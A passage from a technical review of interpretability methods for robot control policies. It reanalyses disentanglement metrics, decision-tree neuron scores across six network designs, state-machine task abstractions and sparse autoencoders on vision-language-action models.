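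Their entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors using the numbers that encode them. The score for size and orientation was 0.08 when they varied independently, and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation became stronger. The median for the uncorrelated pairs stayed at 0.09. The effect was much smaller in two other image collections, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20. When the correlation was strong, one number in the code typically followed size and orientation as they rose together, and another followed the small departures from that pattern.

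Träuble and colleagues attribute this partly to the training methods, which assume that the numbers in the code are independent. Under that assumption, a model with one number for size and one for orientation would assign probability to large objects at small angles, which never appear in the training images. A code that mixes the two factors fits the images better. Policy training makes no such assumption, so this argument doesn't carry over directly to robots. Their warning about measurement still applies, though. Standard scores computed over all the factors failed to reveal the entangled pair, because six factors form fifteen pairs and one bad pair has little effect on the average.

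Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, tested the scores themselves, using codes that they built by hand and whose quality they therefore knew. They started with four independent random numbers, ε₁ to ε₄, each between 0 and 1. Each factor is a blend of them,

y′ᵢ = δ εᵢ + ((1 − δ)/3) × (the sum of the other three),

sorted into five classes. With δ = 1 the factors are independent. With δ = 1/4 every blend is the same average, so all four factors are identical. The code then blends the factors in the same way, with a second setting α in place of δ, and a cosine makes the relation non-linear. With α = 1 each number of the code follows exactly one factor, and with α = 1/4 each follows all four equally.

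Almudévar and Ortega want a score to be 1 whenever α = 1, however strongly the factors depend on each other, and they want the score of a mixed code to rise with that dependence. They reason that if nearly all banana-shaped fruit is yellow, a number that encodes both a fruit's shape and its colour is still mostly about shape.

None of the established scores tested met both requirements. MIG, modularity, Kim and Mnih's score and SAP (another measure of compactness) all stayed below their maximum when the factors were fully dependent. The disentanglement and completeness scores of DCI barely changed with dependence. Those two, along with MIG and SAP, were also below 1 for the perfect code with independent factors. MIG's formula gives almost exactly 1 in that case, so its shortfall may come from how the score was estimated.

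Whether a metric should give a perfect score at δ = 1/4 is debatable, because the four factors are then identical and there is nothing to separate. Moderate dependence is more relevant to robots, and in the car example MIG already loses more than half its value at that level.

Almudévar and Ortega propose two measures instead. *Minimality* is the largest share of a number's information that belongs to a single factor, and *sufficiency* is the largest share of a factor's information that a single number carries:

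minimality of zⱼ = maxᵢ I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(zⱼ; x)

sufficiency for yᵢ = maxⱼ I(zⱼ; yᵢ) / I(yᵢ; x)

Here x is the input, such as an image. If the input fully determines both the code and the factors, the denominators are the entropies of zⱼ and yᵢ. The overall scores are averages over the numbers in the code and over the factors.

The table shows original calculations applying these formulas to three networks with two neurons each, using A and B as the known factors and no calibration. Each cell gives the score when A and B are independent, then the score when they agree 90 per cent of the time.

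| What the two neurons carry | MIG | Modularity | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 / 0.47 | 1 / 0.72 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| A and A | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0.72 | 1 / 1 | 0.50 / 0.77 |
| (A, B) and B | 0.50 / 0.23 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.84 | 1 / 1 |

The perfectly separated network gets the maximum minimality and sufficiency scores in both cases. Sufficiency also identifies the network that has no neuron for B. But for imperfect networks, both measures still depend on behaviour. Stronger agreement between A and B raises the minimality of the mixed network and the sufficiency of the incomplete one, as Almudévar and Ortega's second requirement says it should. That may be reasonable for describing a code, but two policies that behave differently are still not directly comparable.

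Minimality has another advantage for policies that use cameras. When Almudévar and Ortega added random disturbances to a perfect code, minimality was the only score that fell. A neuron that tracks the car's position but also reacts to shadows on the road could therefore score lower on minimality, even if nobody had listed shadows as a factor.

They also tested image networks, 36 trained on each of three image collections, and varied only how strongly the factors depended on each other in the evaluation. This is like putting the same neuron in two cars. Sufficiency remained a good guide to how accurately a classifier given only 1,000 examples could recover the factors from single numbers. The other scores became much poorer guides as dependence grew.

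Both measures need known factors, and Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no paths are a poor substitute for them. A neuron with five equally common response levels has an entropy of 2.32 bits, but any one of its five paths accounts for only 0.72 bit. Its minimality would therefore be 0.31 even if its response depended on speed alone.

### Moving one joint at a time

One way to separate factors that normally change together is to make each one in turn change more than the others. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tried this with a simulated robot arm. Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to recover the physical variables behind images by comparing data collected under different conditions.

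Acartürk and colleagues collected 4,000 runs with each of the arm's six joints as the target, and no run exceeded 40 steps. In every run, a simple feedback controller moved the arm from a random starting pose to a goal pose while two cameras recorded each step. The target joint's goal was at least 0.5 radians from its starting angle, and the other five joints' goals were less than 0.05 radians from theirs. The other joints also moved, but the target joint had at least ten times as far to go as any of them.

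A network then compressed the images into a short code without using joint angles as labels. During training, a penalty pushed whatever distinguished the second half of a run from the first into six chosen numbers in the code. The remaining numbers could hold anything else that helped reconstruct the images. Acartürk and colleagues measured the result with R², the share of the variation in the joint angles that a regression could recover from the code.

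With a code of 32 numbers, the penalty raised the R² of the six chosen numbers from 0.23 to 0.61. It lowered the R² of the whole code from 0.77 to 0.67, so concentrating the information also lost some of it. With a code of 16 numbers, the penalty raised the R² of the chosen six from 0.33 to 0.58. These figures come from a single random seed, so small differences between settings mean little, but the gain for the chosen six is large at both code sizes.

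The result is limited evidence of separate factors, because the method is designed to recover a *block*, the whole group of variables that the runs disturb, without necessarily separating its members. Every joint was the target in some of the runs, so the block contained all six joints. The experiment shows that the arm's pose can be gathered into one part of a code, but not that each joint gets its own number. The network also only encoded images and did not control the arm.

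Acartürk and colleagues also tested only a mild disturbance from the other joints. When they targeted two joints at once and let the others move by up to 0.1 radians, the results hardly changed. A walking robot is a harder case because its hips, knees and ankles all move through large angles in every stride.

### Memory and phases

Wang and colleagues' trees explain a neuron's response only by the current state, although most of the networks they scored carry memory from one step to the next. Suppose a neuron in a pendulum policy responds with 0 if the swing-up began on the left and 1 if it began on the right. Once the rod stands still at the top, the world state is the same in both cases, so both responses fall in the same leaf. If the two cases are equally common, the variance within that leaf is 0.25, the highest possible for responses between 0 and 1. The tree model counts this variance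 as noise, even though the starting side fully determines the response.

Feedback can also make a neuron that stores the past look like one that detects the present. Suppose a neuron stores which side of the lane the car was on one second ago. If the car is still on that side 90 per cent of the time, the neuron carries 0.53 bit about the current side, and its tree will represent it as a slightly unreliable position neuron. Minimality would also need adjusting for such neurons, because x would have to include everything the network has received since the start of the run.

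Consecutive time steps also resemble each other, so the recordings contain less evidence than the same number of independent steps would. If a path applies for one unbroken stretch of ten steps in each of 100 pendulum runs, it has 1,000 recorded steps. That is enough to form a leaf, but the steps are closer to 100 independent observations.

Wang and colleagues suggest temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the foot slid before the knee bent", or decision trees that take time into account. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a whole task as a *finite-state machine*, a diagram of phases, called nodes, with arrows for the possible transitions between them. Its method, ENAP, can build the machine in four steps from human demonstrations or from recordings of a trained policy.

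1. An encoder turns each camera image and robot pose into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar lists. Each group becomes a symbol, and the algorithm determines the number of groups itself.
2. A recurrent network condenses the history of symbols and actions up to each time step. Training rewards it for predicting the next action and symbol, for keeping histories close together while the symbol stays the same, and for moving them apart when it changes.
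3. An adapted version of L*, a classical algorithm for learning such machines, groups similar histories into one node and adds a node when a history resembles none of the existing ones. It then checks whether the machine can reproduce test recordings, and adds nodes where it fails.
4. Each arrow stores the average action that the robot took there. A second network, the residual network, corrects this average in detail, and the two together control the robot.

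The idea behind L* is that two histories belong to the same phase if the same future inputs would lead to the same behaviour. The region definition instead groups moments by their current state. Under the L* definition, the rod that swung up from the left and the one that swung up from the right would share a phase at the top, unless the policy then treated them differently.

One of the machines could return from a later phase to an earlier one to retry a failed insertion. In a Lego-stacking task with a real arm, the "align" phase had an arrow back to itself, which the robot often followed to repeat the adjustment when the brick was not yet ready to insert. When the brick could start in any of six places, the machine had three branches, one for each group of similar starting positions. A decision tree for one time step cannot represent these returns, repetitions and branches, because they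 concern the order of events.

Pan and colleagues compare machines with six measures, using a task in which the arm inserts a peg into a hole:

- the success rate;
- the success rate divided by the number of nodes;
- the average squared error of the stored actions compared with the real ones;
- the share of arrows that lead from a node back to itself;
- how similar images are within a cluster compared with images from different clusters;
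- the average distance between the actions stored on different arrows.

None of these assesses whether separate neurons carry separate factors. Dividing by the number of nodes also strongly favours small machines. A machine with two nodes that succeeds 60 per cent of the time scores 0.30, while one with four nodes that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.20.

Of the machines from three encoders, the best-performing one did not have the most extreme value on every measure. Its stored actions matched the real ones rather loosely. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine learned a general intention without copying the details of individual runs. The residual network may instead have produced much of the behaviour, in which case the readable machine describes less of it. With the encoder of a strong reference policy, ENAP succeeded in 85.6 per cent of peg insertions, compared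 with 86.7 per cent for the reference policy itself. This does not show which explanation is right, because ENAP's rate is for the machine and the residual network together.

The three encoders also produced different machines for the same task. Pan and colleagues think the question of what makes an abstraction good is ill-posed unless its purpose is specified, and they judge theirs by how well the robot performs. They also report that the structure is sensitive to the method's settings.

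This kind of state machine is in one node at a time, so it represents a single factor with several values. If a robot could combine four phases of a stride with three turning directions, the machine might need twelve nodes, and the diagram would not show that phase and direction are separate factors. The machine also depends as much as the decision trees do on how the policy usually behaves. The L* algorithm can test what would happen after any sequence of inputs, but ENAP can only search its recordings. If the robot never drops the peg in those recordings, the machine has no phase for picking it up again.

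### Breaking the correlation

The most direct way to compare networks fairly would be to record all their responses on the same set of states, so that differences in the scores would come from the networks alone. For the pendulum, a grid of 100 angles and 100 velocities has 10,000 points, about as many as Wang and colleagues' recordings have steps. But for a robot with twelve state variables, a grid with only ten values per variable would need a trillion points. Many of them would be states that no working policy ever reaches, where a network may respond strangely without affecting how the robot behaves.

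Pooling the recordings of all the policies would keep the states realistic, but every score would change whenever someone added another policy to the comparison. Networks with memory cause a further problem because they need a whole sequence of observations. In a sequence recorded from another policy, the observations result from that policy's actions rather than the network's own.

In a simulator, an experimenter can also reset the robot to chosen states and make A and B vary independently. Acartürk and colleagues did the equivalent for their images in a separate experiment, sampling poses independently and changing one joint while holding the other five fixed. With these data, the method could try to recover individual joint angles. Its root-mean-square error ranged from about 7 degrees for the best joint to 27 for the worst, close to that of a supervised method given labels for 5 per cent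 of the data. However, each data point required 26 images, and the full set contained about 260,000.

Resets cannot remove every dependence, because some combinations are physically impossible. For example, the arm simulator rejects poses that would put the arm through the table. If the network has memory, the experimenter must also choose the contents of that memory at each reset, and an empty memory may never occur with the chosen physical state in normal operation.

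Without a simulator, an analyst can give rare combinations more weight in the existing recordings. In the car example, each step in which A and B disagree would count nine times as much as each of the others, so that all four combinations carry equal weight. By a standard formula, 10,000 independent steps weighted this way give estimates only about as precise as 3,600 equally weighted steps would. If the car never points left while it is left of the centre, the recordings contain no steps of that kind to reweight, and the analyst cannot tell from them alone whether a neuron follows the car's position or its heading.

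## What the scores found for six network designs

In the first systematic test of their three scores, Wang and colleagues trained six kinds of small network on the same three tasks. The neural circuit policy (NCP) had the highest mutual information gap on every task. Its lead is less clear on the other two scores, and part of it depends on the size limit for the decision trees.

### The six designs

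The fully connected network is the simplest of the six designs and the only one without memory. Each neuron receives the responses of every neuron in the previous layer, and nothing carries over from one time step to the next.

- The **GRU** (gated recurrent unit) stores a list of numbers, its state, and learned gates control how much of the state each new observation overwrites.
- The **LSTM** (long short-term memory) also uses gates but keeps a second list, the cell state, for longer storage.
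- The **ODE-RNN** lets its state change continuously between observations according to a learned differential equation, and updates it when an observation arrives.
- The **CfC** (closed-form continuous-time network) replaces a differential equation of this kind with a formula that approximates its solution.
- The **NCP** combines a particular differential equation for each neuron with sparse wiring.

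An NCP has four layers. Sensory neurons take in the observation, interneurons process it, command neurons combine the results, and motor neurons output the action. Command neurons also connect to each other, which gives the network part of its memory. Wang and colleagues set the number of connections separately for each task.

| Connections in the NCP | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
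| Each sensory neuron reaches | 4 of 10 interneurons | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Each interneuron reaches | 3 of 4 command neurons | 5 of 10 | 5 of 8 |
| Links among command neurons | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Each motor neuron receives from | 3 of 4 command neurons | 4 of 10 | 4 of 8 |

The wiring is therefore sparse at the input and fairly dense at the command neurons, the ones the scores describe.

Each neuron's state x follows the *liquid time-constant* equation

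dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A,

where τ and A are constants and f is a learned function of the inputs and the current states. The right-hand side equals −x/τ + f (A − x). Without any input signal (f = 0), x decays towards zero at a speed set by τ. A larger f pulls x towards A and also makes it react faster. If τ and A are both 1, for example, f = 1 brings x to 0.5, while f = 9 brings it to 0.9 five times as quickly. The CfC's formula approximates this same equation, which makes the CfC the NCP's closest relative among the six.

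To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues gave the other designs an extra layer as large as the NCP's interneuron layer. The LSTM is slightly awkward to compare because its two lists together hold twice as many numbers as the other networks' states. The published trees for the pendulum cover only four of the LSTM's eight numbers.

The input to these small networks differs by task. The pendulum policy receives three observed numbers directly. In HalfCheetah, a dense layer first turns 17 measurements of the body into 256 features, and in driving, an image network turns each camera picture into 1,280 features. Each design had five training runs on the first two tasks, but for driving Wang and colleagues give only one figure per design and no measure of spread.

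### The scores

Each cell gives neuron-response variance (lower is better), then MIG and modularity (higher is better).

| Network | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.024 / 0.301 / 0.941 | 0.019 / 0.182 / 0.962 | 0.012 / 0.135 / 0.970 |
| GRU | 0.033 / 0.276 / 0.910 | 0.026 / 0.183 / 0.971 | 0.016 / 0.161 / 0.980 |
| LSTM | 0.022 / 0.230 / 0.936 | 0.011 / 0.145 / 0.960 | 0.017 / 0.195 / 0.985 |
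| ODE-RNN | 0.029 / 0.306 / 0.938 | 0.021 / 0.188 / 0.970 | 0.015 / 0.159 / 0.977 |
| CfC | 0.027 / 0.289 / 0.907 | 0.023 / 0.160 / 0.963 | 0.019 / 0.139 / 0.968 |
| NCP | 0.024 / 0.365 / 0.955 | 0.011 / 0.216 / 0.979 | 0.007 / 0.390 / 0.977 |

The NCP's MIG of 0.365 on the pendulum is the highest for that task but far below the maximum of 1. How much the NCP's leads mean depends on how much the five runs of each design varied. On the pendulum, it leads the ODE-RNN by 0.059, and the two designs have spreads of 0.052 and 0.041. On HalfCheetah, the lead is only 0.028, with spreads of 0.042 and 0.029, so another five runs could easily reverse the order. The lead is by far the largest in driving, where the NCP has twice the MIG of the second-placed LSTM. But the driving scores have no spread, so it is hard to know whether a second network of each design would score similarly.

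Wang and colleagues conclude that the NCP has the best disentanglement in all three tasks, although they call its modularity in driving, where the LSTM and the GRU both score higher, only comparable with the best. The LSTM also has the lowest variance on the pendulum and nearly ties with the NCP on HalfCheetah, but its MIG is the lowest of all on both tasks. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that an LSTM neuron's response stays nearly constant within each path but does not identify the path uniquely. This would happen if a neuron responded almost identically on two different paths.

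On HalfCheetah, the NCP has the highest modularity score even though it has the fewest paths, about 39 compared with 56 to 60 for the other designs. This makes its score more impressive, because a high score is easier to reach with more paths.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger network, a pre-trained Decision Transformer, which generates actions much as a language model generates words. It earned a reward of around 10,000 on HalfCheetah, well above any of the small networks. Scoring 128 neurons from its last hidden layer gave a variance of 0.007, an MIG of 0.167 and a modularity of 0.981. Its modularity is higher than that of all six small networks, but a longer list of paths can inflate modularity, and trees for 128 neurons produce a far longer list. Its MIG, which a longer list does not inflate, is slightly below the average of the six.

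### Neurons for gait, stumbling and lane position

The clearest example of a readable neuron is in the HalfCheetah NCP and follows the phases of the gait. Wang and colleagues drew its tree with six leaves, separated mainly by the angle of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin.

This drawing also explains one of the "conflict" labels in the published lists of paths. The tree tests the back thigh angle twice, at −0.3 and −0.5 radians, so one leaf covers the angles in between. The list in the appendix replaces this leaf with "conflict" and gives the neighbouring path, for angles below −0.5, as everything below −0.27. The error came from simplifying the tree's conditions, not from the tree itself.

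In driving, one NCP neuron has four leaves, which Wang and colleagues label as on the left, on the right, on the right but pointing left, and stable at the centre. The neuron distinguishes a car that is already steering back from one that is not, but only on the right side of the lane.

Wang and colleagues measured the forward-flip rewards already mentioned, and also the reward after the early-touchdown response of the neuron linked to stumbling.

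| Average reward | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the early-touchdown response | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 |
| After all other steps | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 |
| After the forward-flip response | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 |
| After all other steps | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 |

After the early-touchdown response, the reward is 13 per cent lower than usual for two steps. Wang and colleagues explain that the foot lands too soon and brakes the robot. By the fourth step, however, the reward is 16 per cent higher than after other steps, which is surprising because the robot has just tripped.

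The table contains enough information to work out how often these responses occur, which Wang and colleagues do not report. Let p be the share of time steps with the forward-flip response, and m the average reward over all steps. In runs of 1,000 steps, m is practically the same whether the reward is read one step later or four. This gives two equations:

7.145 p + 5.360 (1 − p) = m

4.998 p + 6.664 (1 − p) = m

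The solution is p = 0.38 and m = 6.03, which also fits the columns for two and three steps almost exactly. The same calculation for early touchdown gives p = 0.24 and the same m.

The neuron therefore gives one of its two "stumbling" responses in about 62 per cent of time steps. A robot that tripped this often could hardly average a reward of 6.03 per step, about what the NCP policies normally earned, so most of these responses must occur during ordinary strides, when the body speeds up and slows down anyway. The reward differences also nearly cancel out over the four steps, as they would in a regular rhythm.

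An alarm that used the published range for forward flips would go off in more than a third of all steps. The neuron may still respond most strongly just before a real fall, as the example images suggest, but a useful alarm would need a stricter threshold, tested against a list of actual falls.

### Changing the tree settings

Wang and colleagues varied the minimum leaf size and the pruning on the pendulum. They reported that the best design under each measure stayed consistent across these settings for variance, MIG, decision-path accuracy and logic conflict, and somewhat less so for modularity. The table gives the MIG for each setting.

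| Tree setting | Fully connected | GRU | LSTM | ODE-RNN | CfC | NCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves of at least 1% | 0.282 | 0.263 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.243 | 0.346 |
| Standard (10%) | 0.301 | 0.276 | 0.230 | 0.306 | 0.289 | 0.365 |
| Leaves of at least 20% | 0.380 | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.317 | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| Weaker pruning | 0.028 | 0.269 | 0.203 | 0.289 | 0.254 | 0.340 |
| Stronger pruning | 0.348 | 0.307 | 0.255 | 0.314 | 0.357 | 0.366 |

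The NCP comes first in four of the five rows. With leaves of at least 20 per cent, the fully connected network overtakes it, and with stronger pruning the CfC is only 0.01 behind. (The fully connected network's 0.028 is probably a misprint for 0.28, given its other values.)

The NCP's own MIG hardly changes, ranging from 0.340 to 0.366. Most of the change comes from the other networks, which all score higher when larger leaves or stronger pruning make their trees smaller. The fully connected network's score rises by almost 0.1 between the smallest and largest leaf sizes, although its weights and behaviour do not change.

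A calculation with an imaginary neuron shows how this can happen. The neuron indicates which of four equally common speed levels a robot is moving at. It is right 80 per cent of the time and otherwise off by one level, and no other neuron carries any information about speed. If its tree has four leaves, one for each level, the MIG is 0.53. If the tree can only separate the slower half from the faster half, it describes the neuron in less detail, but the MIG rises to 0.76. This is because mistakes between neighbouring levels matter less when the two levels share a leaf.

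Variance is about as stable as MIG, but the LSTM does best on it, with the lowest value in four of the five settings, while the NCP ranges from first to fourth. On modularity, the NCP comes first only in the standard setting and fourth in two others. The modularity scores of every design except the NCP also differ, without explanation, between the main results and the robustness analysis, which supposedly use the same settings. The GRU, for example, scores 0.910 in the main results and 0.955 in the robustness analysis. In the robustness analysis, the NCP's lead on the pendulum is only 0.0001.

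### Networks that behave differently

Some of the six designs performed better than others, so some of the differences in their scores may come from behaviour. On the pendulum, the average reward ranged from −468 for the LSTM to −560 for the GRU. The NCP averaged −557, short of the target of −500. Its runs varied a lot, so some probably stopped at the maximum number of training steps without reaching the target.

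On HalfCheetah, the NCP earned the highest and most consistent reward, averaging 5,823 with a spread of 513. The other designs averaged between 3,473 and 5,195, with spreads of 1,400 or more, so their scores combine results from good and poor runners. Some of the NCP's advantage on this task could come from its gait. A robot with a steady gait repeats a narrow set of postures, and a neuron may be easier to describe over these postures than over the states of a robot that keeps stumbling.

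In driving, performance is the share of the route that the car covered without crashing. The fully connected network, the LSTM and the NCP all scored 1.00, the CfC 0.99, the GRU 0.92 and the ODE-RNN only 0.42. The ODE-RNN's separation scores therefore come from a policy that had not learned the task, yet its MIG of 0.159 is higher than the fully connected network's 0.135. A controller can evidently do this task very well with neurons that are poorly separated, as measured by MIG.

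### Sparse wiring or small trees?

Sparse wiring alone does not explain the NCP's MIG, because a command neuron with few inputs can still mix all the body measurements. In the HalfCheetah network, the dense layer before the NCP combines all 17 measurements in each of its 256 features. Each interneuron receives about 51 of those features, and each command neuron receives input from about ten interneurons. At most, sparse wiring could make training more likely to find a simple response.

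The responses of the NCP's neurons do seem to be simple. On HalfCheetah, its trees have an average of 3.9 paths per neuron, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the other designs, and three of the ten published trees consist of a single test. But simple responses can still overlap. Four of the ten trees start with almost the same test of the back foot's angle. Neurons 0 and 1 test only this angle, with thresholds of −0.05 and −0.04 radians, and neurons 5 and 6 test it first, with thresholds of −0.02 and −0.06. The calibration of MIG removes much of the penalty for such repetition.

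The driving NCP has the highest MIG in the study, but two of its neurons have nearly identical thresholds for speed. The driving GRU also has two neurons with similar thresholds, which split the heading error at 0.04 and then at 0.09 and 0.10, and the GRU's MIG is less than half the NCP's.

The GRU is also the best evidence that small trees don't fully explain the NCP's lead. In driving, the GRU has slightly fewer paths per neuron than the NCP (3.9 compared with 4.1), so tree size would favour the GRU. The NCP's relatively high decision-path accuracy is further evidence. In the pendulum task, however, tree size seems to account for a good part of the lead, because most of it disappears when all the trees have to be small.

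Even if the difference between the networks is real, the wiring may not be the cause, because the NCP also uses a different equation for its neurons. The CfC approximates the same equation without the sparse wiring, and its MIG is lower in all three tasks, most clearly in driving (0.139 compared with 0.390). This is only weak evidence that the wiring matters, because the two networks also process their inputs differently and the CfC's formula is only an approximation. A cleaner test would train liquid neurons with dense wiring and a GRU with the NCP's sparse wiring, and score both against the same fixed list of state variables.

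## Single neurons, directions and sparse features

Wang and colleagues' scores are based on the premise that one neuron should represent one strategy. This is reasonable for a layer of four or ten neurons, which an engineer can inspect one at a time. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a factor may instead correspond to a *direction*, a fixed combination of many neurons' responses, in which case no single neuron represents it.

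### Two neurons with two or three factors

Let A and B be two independent factors that each follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Two neurons combine them after a rotation by an angle θ:

z₁ = A cos θ + B sin θ + noise

z₂ = B cos θ − A sin θ + noise

The noise is independent for each neuron, with a variance of 1/15. Without rotation, neuron 1 follows A and neuron 2 follows B. The table shows an original calculation of the information about A, in bits. The figures for B are the same with the two neurons swapped.

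| Rotation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Gap | Both neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10° | 1.73 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| 20° | 1.27 | 0.08 | 1.19 | 2.00 |
| 45° | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

MIG is based on the gap between the best and second-best neuron, which falls from 2 bits to 0. The last column never changes, because a later layer can rotate the responses back.

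Training may still favor unrotated factors. In a small fully connected network, a function such as tanh acts on each neuron separately, so single neurons are treated differently from other directions. Most large robot policies are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. No such function acts on the separate numbers in that list, so there is little reason for any one of them to match a factor.

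A layer can also hold more factors than it has neurons. Suppose factor 1 gives two neurons the responses (1, 0), factor 2 gives (−0.5, 0.87) and factor 3 gives (−0.5, −0.87). These three directions are 120 degrees apart. A later layer can read each factor by measuring how far the responses point in that factor's direction and treating negative values as zero. If only one factor is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are 0. If two are present, each of them has a reading of 0.5, which is weaker but still usable. If all three are present, the responses cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

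Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. It works well for factors that rarely occur together, such as grasping a bowl, opening a drawer and turning a knob. No rotation could give each of these three factors its own neuron, because there are only two. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that superposition is why people cannot name what a single number in a large robot policy stands for.

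### 128 neurons in a Decision Transformer

Size became a problem when Wang and colleagues extended their method to the Decision Transformer. They suggest choosing a "bottleneck" layer in such models, and used the last hidden layer at the latest time step. This layer produces three lists of 128 numbers, for predicting the reward, the next state and the action, and they kept the action list. On one of the resulting paths, the front tip of the body is moving down at 1.96 or faster and the back shin's angle is at most −0.26.

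The MIG of 0.167 has a spread of 0.088, more than half its value, so the comparison with the compact networks is loose. The larger difficulty is that 128 trees produce far more paths than a person can take in. Wang and colleagues therefore tried *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction in which the responses vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first four components account for 67 per cent of the variance and the first ten for 82 per cent. They extracted the list of factors from the leading components only, but still interpreted all 128 neurons.

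They left open whether the shorter list contains about as much information as the full one, and how much it depends on the method and its settings. There are reasons to expect problems with both. A response that switches between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25 if it is on half the time, but only 0.0099 if it is on 1 per cent of the time, so a signal for a rare slip could easily fall into the 18 per cent of the variance that the ten components leave out. The sixth, seventh and eighth components hold 2.8, 2.5 and 2.2 per cent of the variance, which are close enough that another set of recordings could rotate the components into different mixtures.

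The shorter list also works poorly with scores for single neurons. Each component is a direction that can combine all 128 neurons, so a neuron matches a component's paths only if the neuron's axis lies close to that direction. A policy could encode its factors in perfectly separate directions and still get a low MIG. Principal components cannot undo superposition either, because there are never more of them than neurons.

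### Learning a dictionary of directions

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites a layer's responses as a few active features from a large dictionary. Its directions need not be at right angles, and there can be more of them than neurons. For a list of responses x, the activity of feature i is

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

and the autoencoder rebuilds the responses as

x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ,

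where uᵢ is the feature's direction, with length 1, and m is the size of the dictionary. Training sets the weights w, b, c and u to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, so that most features are zero at any moment. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active features.

With three directions in its dictionary, an autoencoder could represent the three crowded factors as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The penalty also favors the right directions. For rebuilding the responses (1, 0), it is 1 if a feature points that way, but 1.41 if the only features nearby point 45 degrees to either side. This preference is a built-in assumption, and Locatello and colleagues proved that any such method needs one. It suits factors that are usually absent, but does not help with the two bell-curve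 factors above, which are almost never zero and form a round cloud with no preferred directions.

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. It divides its input into *tokens*, such as image patches or words, and each layer holds one list of numbers per token. Researchers record these lists while the robot works, train an autoencoder on the lists from one layer, and then try to interpret the features it learns.

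Two policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, appear repeatedly in this work. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a vision-language backbone and a separate action expert, which outputs a short series of continuous movements. Researchers usually test both in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects.

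An autoencoder can reconstruct a layer's responses with little error and still lose information the policy needs. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* by replacing a layer's responses with their reconstruction while the policy was running. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68 per cent to zero. Layer 31 had the highest success rate of the four layers tested, at 34.8 per cent. Jin and colleagues explain that small errors can push an action token into a neighbouring value. The robot then typically barely moves, so its observations stay the same and it remains stalled. In the same test, π0.5 succeeded in at least 95 per cent of runs at every layer tested.

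### Matching features to events

The features in a dictionary have no labels, so Jin and colleagues look for features whose activity changes at important moments in a task. They identify those moments without using the features. An algorithm selects the fewest points on the path of the robot's hand that closely approximate the path when joined by straight lines. Each run has about four to seven of these points, called keyframes. A second step groups similar keyframes from the same task by camera image, robot state and progress through the task. Groups that occur in at least half of the runs count as events. In OpenVLA's runs on one set of ten tasks, 36 of 48 groups met this threshold.

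A feature scores well if its activity around an event looks like a pulse, a step up or a step down. The score ignores the average level, so constant strong activity does not raise it. A vision-language model describes the OpenVLA events with words such as "approach" or "release", but these descriptions do not affect the scores. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

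They then switched off the best-scoring features one at a time and ran the policy. The table gives the success rates in per cent. For comparison, it includes features chosen for high average activity over the whole task and features chosen at random.

| Part of the policy | No change | Event score | Average activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
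| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

The event score picked out more influential features in OpenVLA but had no advantage in π0.5. Switching off single features made little difference in π0.5's backbone, while almost any highly active feature in its action expert was essential. Even in OpenVLA, the features chosen for particular events do not seem to be specific to them. When Jin and colleagues switched off a feature, success fell nearly as much on other tasks as on the tasks for which they had chosen it. They conclude that many of these features belong to computations that several tasks share.

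The events also depend entirely on the hand's motion. If an object slips while the hand continues on its normal path, there may be no keyframe, so slips are again a hard case.

### Matching features to a list of concepts

Ahmed and colleagues start from a list of concepts fixed in advance. Some describe the state of the task, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the next action, such as "gripper closing next". The labels for when each concept is true come from the simulator in simulation, and from joint sensors and camera images on a real robot.

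For each feature and concept, they calculate

precision = (times the feature fires while the concept is true) ÷ (times the feature fires)

recall = (times the feature fires while the concept is true) ÷ (times the concept is true).

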